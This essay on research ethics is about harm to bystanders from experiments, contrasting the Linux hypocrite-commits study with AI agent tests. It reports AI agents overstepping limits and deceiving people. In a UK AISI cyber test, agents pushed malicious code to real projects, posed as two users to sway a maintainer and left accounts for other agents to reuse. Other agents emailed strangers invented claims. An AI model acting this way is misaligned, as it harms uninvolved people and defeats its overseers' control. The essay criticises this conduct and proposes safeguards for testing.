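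The project's supervisor, Kangjie Lu, consulted the university's IRB only afterwards. The researchers reported that the board found the study was "not human research" and gave them an exemption letter. These are different findings, because exempt research involves human subjects by definition, but neither required the board to weigh the experiment's effects on the maintainers. This was normal for the field, since boards generally don't expect to review computer science experiments, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*.

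A different Minnesota project set off the dispute in April 2021 with a buggy patch based on the output of an experimental bug-finding tool. Linux developers suspected that the experiment was still going on. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reported that one of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the whole university from contributing. The suspicion was wrong, but maintainers were already undoing the university's earlier patches by the time the full story came out. They later stopped undoing most of them, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

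Four patches led to an emergency check of years of honest work, and the ban also affected Minnesota programmers who had nothing to do with the experiment. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, and the university counselled Lu on the mistakes.

In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of four researchers who had complained to the conference that accepted the paper argued that any harmful effect of an experiment without consent is unethical, "wasted time included". The commenter was right to count lost time as a harm, especially for people who maintain software that others depend on, though the rule taken literally would forbid sending anyone a survey invitation.

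### Emails from the AI Village

The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a project that gives AI agents computers, email accounts and an open-ended goal. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four of the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, according to a blog post by the organisers that Willison (2025) quotes in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails can't have reached the people they were meant for.

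AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gave AI agents the goal of doing "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" during Christmas week. The kickoff message explained that an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, so the organisers were asking for many acts and a reply from every stranger. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers.

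Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, posted that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Another programmer, Dan Abramov, wrote back that spamming people is not a kindness. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied, "Stop." The email to Pike included a notice that the project publishes conversations with its agents by default, so it could use even a complaint as material.

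Adam Binksmith, one of the organisers, defended giving the agents email accounts. The project tests how well agents do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which require contacting people. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time, but accepted that the organisers should probably have acted when the agents first wrote to charities. The organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. When the agents turned to open-source projects instead, the organisers ruled out unrequested code contributions and comments too.

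Binksmith was probably right about the time. If 100 of the 300 emails arrived and each took a minute to read, recipients lost less than two hours in total. But strangers get no say in whether someone else's experiment is worth a minute of their time, and the total lost grows quickly if every team with an agent makes the same calculation.

Willison objected mainly that no one had reviewed the emails before they went out. Reviewing all 300 at two minutes each would have taken only ten hours over two weeks, and a reviewer would have noticed the invented facts on the first morning.

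### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, agents running on seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. They mostly tried to get malicious code into other people's software, partly by deceiving the people responsible for it.

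The agents had no instructions to deceive anyone and no rules about what was off limits online. A mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible in some runs, but that doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, did the most to stop the worst attack. He noticed the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer. An agent posing as two users told him in detail why he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Demir tested the code on an isolated system, confirmed that it was malicious and did not back down, and the maintainer rejected the code. The maintainer and another developer also received deceptive emails.

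Demir did not know he had been arguing with an AI until AISI contacted him. He told Reuters he had thought it was human "because it was clearly lying to me" (Carrier Management, 2026).

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity had happened, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted the other people affected.

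That was a better debriefing than the members of r/ChangeMyView got. But AISI uses a narrow idea of harm when it says it found no resulting "real-world harm". Demir spent time fighting off an attack and doubted his own judgement because two invented people told him to, which would count as harm in a psychology experiment. AISI also admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and "resting on human vigilance". The test therefore relied partly on Demir and the maintainer to prevent harm, although neither knew it was a test.

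AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and rethink how it designs them. It made these changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could then resume most testing, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October. Researchers who want to give an agent internet access must now justify it. AISI also set out to search close to four million messages in old test transcripts for similar behaviour that it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

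OpenAI said it would review the conditions under which outside testers use its models, including internet access and the rules for stopping a test, according to CyberScoop.

### Nine runs in 43

Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 11% to 35%.

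The agents weren't independent. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Suppose, as an invented example, that three of the nine agents that went out of bounds did so on their own, and the other six did so only because they found what those three had left. The rate for an agent starting fresh would be 3 in 43, or 7%. In the most extreme case, where a single agent started everything, that rate would be about 2%.

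The comparison with OpenAI's model has the same flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs, but in that run it used access that another agent had left behind. Nobody can tell from these figures how often it would have gone out of bounds alone. The runs also shared causes of failure, including the faulty instructions, so they might have gone wrong together even if no agent had left anything for the others.

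The danger to bystanders may be greater when runs influence each other, even if a reviewer might find 7% more reassuring than 21%. A team that misses the first failure among independent runs has learned too late about one run, but among connected runs that failure also makes the next more likely, and several agents may go after the same person. Reviewers should therefore ask about the whole batch. A sensible rule would be to stop every run as soon as one agent contacts an outsider, and to clean up anything that agent left online before starting again.

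The 21% figure also comes from a single challenge run under unusually permissive conditions, so multiplying it by the number of people who use AI agents at work would be a mistake.

### Is a targeted maintainer a human subject?

The Common Rule covers only people a study collects information about. An agent AISI was testing interacted with the maintainer, but AISI was measuring whether the agent could solve a challenge. AISI didn't need the maintainer's replies for that and had never planned to get any. So the maintainer probably wasn't a human subject even under this American rule, which wouldn't normally bind a British government body.

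An AI agent under test can harm strangers who aren't human subjects in the study, just as a researcher driving to an interview can injure a cyclist. But the researcher has passed a driving test and carries insurance, while a team that releases an agent on the internet may have nothing comparable. If a review board asks only about human subjects, it will send the team a letter that looks like permission.

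The Minnesota board's finding is harder to defend. In their apology, quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, the researchers wrote that they wanted to identify problems with "the patching process", which consists largely of people reading patches. Whether those people notice a planted flaw is information about them, and the researchers obtained it by writing to them under false names. A board could reasonably have treated the maintainers as subjects and then asked whether the study met the conditions for waiving consent.

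AI Village falls between the two. Its organisers were studying agents, but they measured success by whether people confirmed they appreciated a message. If the project counts as research, anyone who replied looks rather like a subject, but someone who got annoyed and deleted the email does not.

It would be better to recognise a separate duty to people outside the study than to widen the definition of a human subject to include everyone an agent contacts. Under the wider definition, researchers would need consent, or a waiver, for people whom nobody can name in advance. Boards would have to forbid such tests or waive consent so routinely that the requirement became meaningless.

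### The Menlo Report

Computing researchers already have guidance that recognises such a duty. According to Bit by Bit's *6.4 Four principles*, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a commission in 2010 after ethical failures by computer security researchers. The commission produced *The Menlo Report* (2012), which applies the three Belmont principles to research on information and communication technology and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

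The Menlo Report's most important change for bystanders is that its first principle, respect for persons, covers people who are affected by a study without being its targets. Researchers are supposed to start by identifying everyone with a stake in the work, including the owners of computers and networks it might affect. They should weigh harms to all of these people and plan how to limit any harm that occurs. Under the fourth principle, they should also be open about their methods and accountable for what they do.

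The Menlo Report applies more clearly to the Linux experiment than the Common Rule did. The maintainers and the people who run Linux were obviously affected, whether or not they were subjects. Under it, the researchers would have had to explain why they couldn't ask a few senior maintainers first, much as researchers should normally ask a forum's moderators. Those maintainers could have kept the experiment secret and made sure that no flawed patch got into Linux.

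But Menlo is non-binding guidance, and it had been available for eight years when the Minnesota researchers sent their patches. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013), written by two of Menlo's authors and a colleague, acknowledges that researchers are under pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on their grants, and that ethics can conflict with all of these. Menlo relies on researchers to apply it to themselves, so it is least effective when those pressures are strong.

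Newer proposals on third-party risk come mostly from security specialists. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, tells organisations to work out how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it short-lived credentials that staff can revoke, and to practise an emergency shutdown. This is more concrete than Menlo and was written with AI agents in mind, but it focuses mainly on protecting systems and networks, so it may miss harms that involve no break-in, such as an agent emailing a stranger a false story.

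### How much realism is worth

The case for letting agents onto the real internet is that sealed tests can mislead. A criminal would have internet access, so a test without it may make a model look safer than it is. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect their surroundings aren't real. AISI also learned something from its accident, which was the first time it had seen a model try to manipulate real people unprompted.

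That last point doesn't justify the set-up, because AISI wasn't trying to find out whether agents would deceive strangers. It allowed internet access mainly so that the agents could download tools. A store of approved tools on a closed network would have served that purpose.

The later research also weakens the case for realism. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation for AISI and found the same behaviour without involving any bystanders. The model often reasoned, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. If they are right, closed tests lose less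 useful evidence than their critics fear.

Some questions do need people, such as whether an agent's lies would fool an experienced maintainer. Researchers could hire maintainers to work on a copy of a project for a month, warn them that some contributors may be malicious AI agents, and tell them afterwards which ones were. The maintainers would be more suspicious than usual, so the study would underestimate the danger. That underestimate is worth accepting when the alternative is to try the lies on someone like Demir.

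A closed network keeps a test agent away from strangers' systems more reliably than instructions do. Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* that, in later simulations by AISI, the model carried out attacks outside the scope of a security test even when told not to. Blocking a single tool may not be enough either. Willison realised that if AI Village disabled its agents' email, an agent with free use of a browser could open another account.

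Researchers need to check that a network they believe is closed really is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which models gained access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts. That incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only after finding the missing set in August, so it could not have told the people affected for at least half a year.

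### A bystander assessment

Before running an agent that could reach outsiders, a team should write down whom the agent could reach, what would stop it, who will monitor it, who will tell the people affected and who will make amends. Suppose a university team plans to give an agent a budget, an email account and a browser to see whether it can organise a small charity concert.

| Question | What went wrong before | Plan for the concert |
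|---|---|---|
| Whom could the agent reach? | AI Village's agents could pursue their goal by writing to anyone | Ask 30 venues, musicians and caterers beforehand whether they will deal with an AI agent |
| What would stop it reaching others? | AISI's agents had open internet access | Email works only for those 30 addresses, and the browser can't submit forms or open accounts |
| Who is watching? | AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm after three days | A person approves each message, and software pauses the agent if it tries another route |
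| Who will tell the people affected? | Anthropic found one incident months later | A named researcher contacts anyone reached by mistake within a day |
| Who will make amends? | Linux maintainers had to recheck Minnesota's patches | The team sets money aside for wasted time and cancelled bookings |

The first answer is the hardest to get right, because agents find routes that nobody thought of. The team should ask someone who didn't design the test to spend an afternoon trying to reach an outsider from the agent's computer. If that person succeeds, the list of 30 names is wrong and the test isn't ready.

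Asking the venues beforehand makes the test somewhat less realistic, since they may be more patient with an agent they are expecting. But they can still turn down its offers, misunderstand it or stop answering, which is most of what the team wants to study. The agent should also identify itself as an AI in every message and give a phone number that a person answers.

The team should tell people what happened even when the agent's attempt to deceive them failed. Someone who fended off a fake colleague may otherwise keep distrusting a real one, or may have opened a file that still needs checking. The message should come from a person, explain which accounts were false and offer technical help. It shouldn't ask for an interview, at least not the same day.

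Amends can be as modest as a day's pay for each person who had to deal with an agent, which would cost a government institute or an AI company almost nothing. Paying it would also give testers a reason to count those people, which they otherwise have little incentive to do. For an open-source project, money for a security review may be more useful than an apology.

If an IRB says it has no authority over the test, the assessment should go to someone outside the team who can stop it, such as the institution's head of security, and to a person from the kind of community the agent might reach. A maintainer, for example, would have seen at once what was wrong with the Linux experiment. Funders could require the assessment as a condition of funding, and companies could require it before giving researchers access to their models. OpenAI's review of outside testers might allow this.

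None of this needs to slow down ordinary work. If someone has confirmed that the agent's computer has no network connection, the assessment is one line long. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Medical researchers apply the same standard when they deliberately infect volunteers with flu. They quarantine the volunteers rather than rely on them to avoid infecting others.
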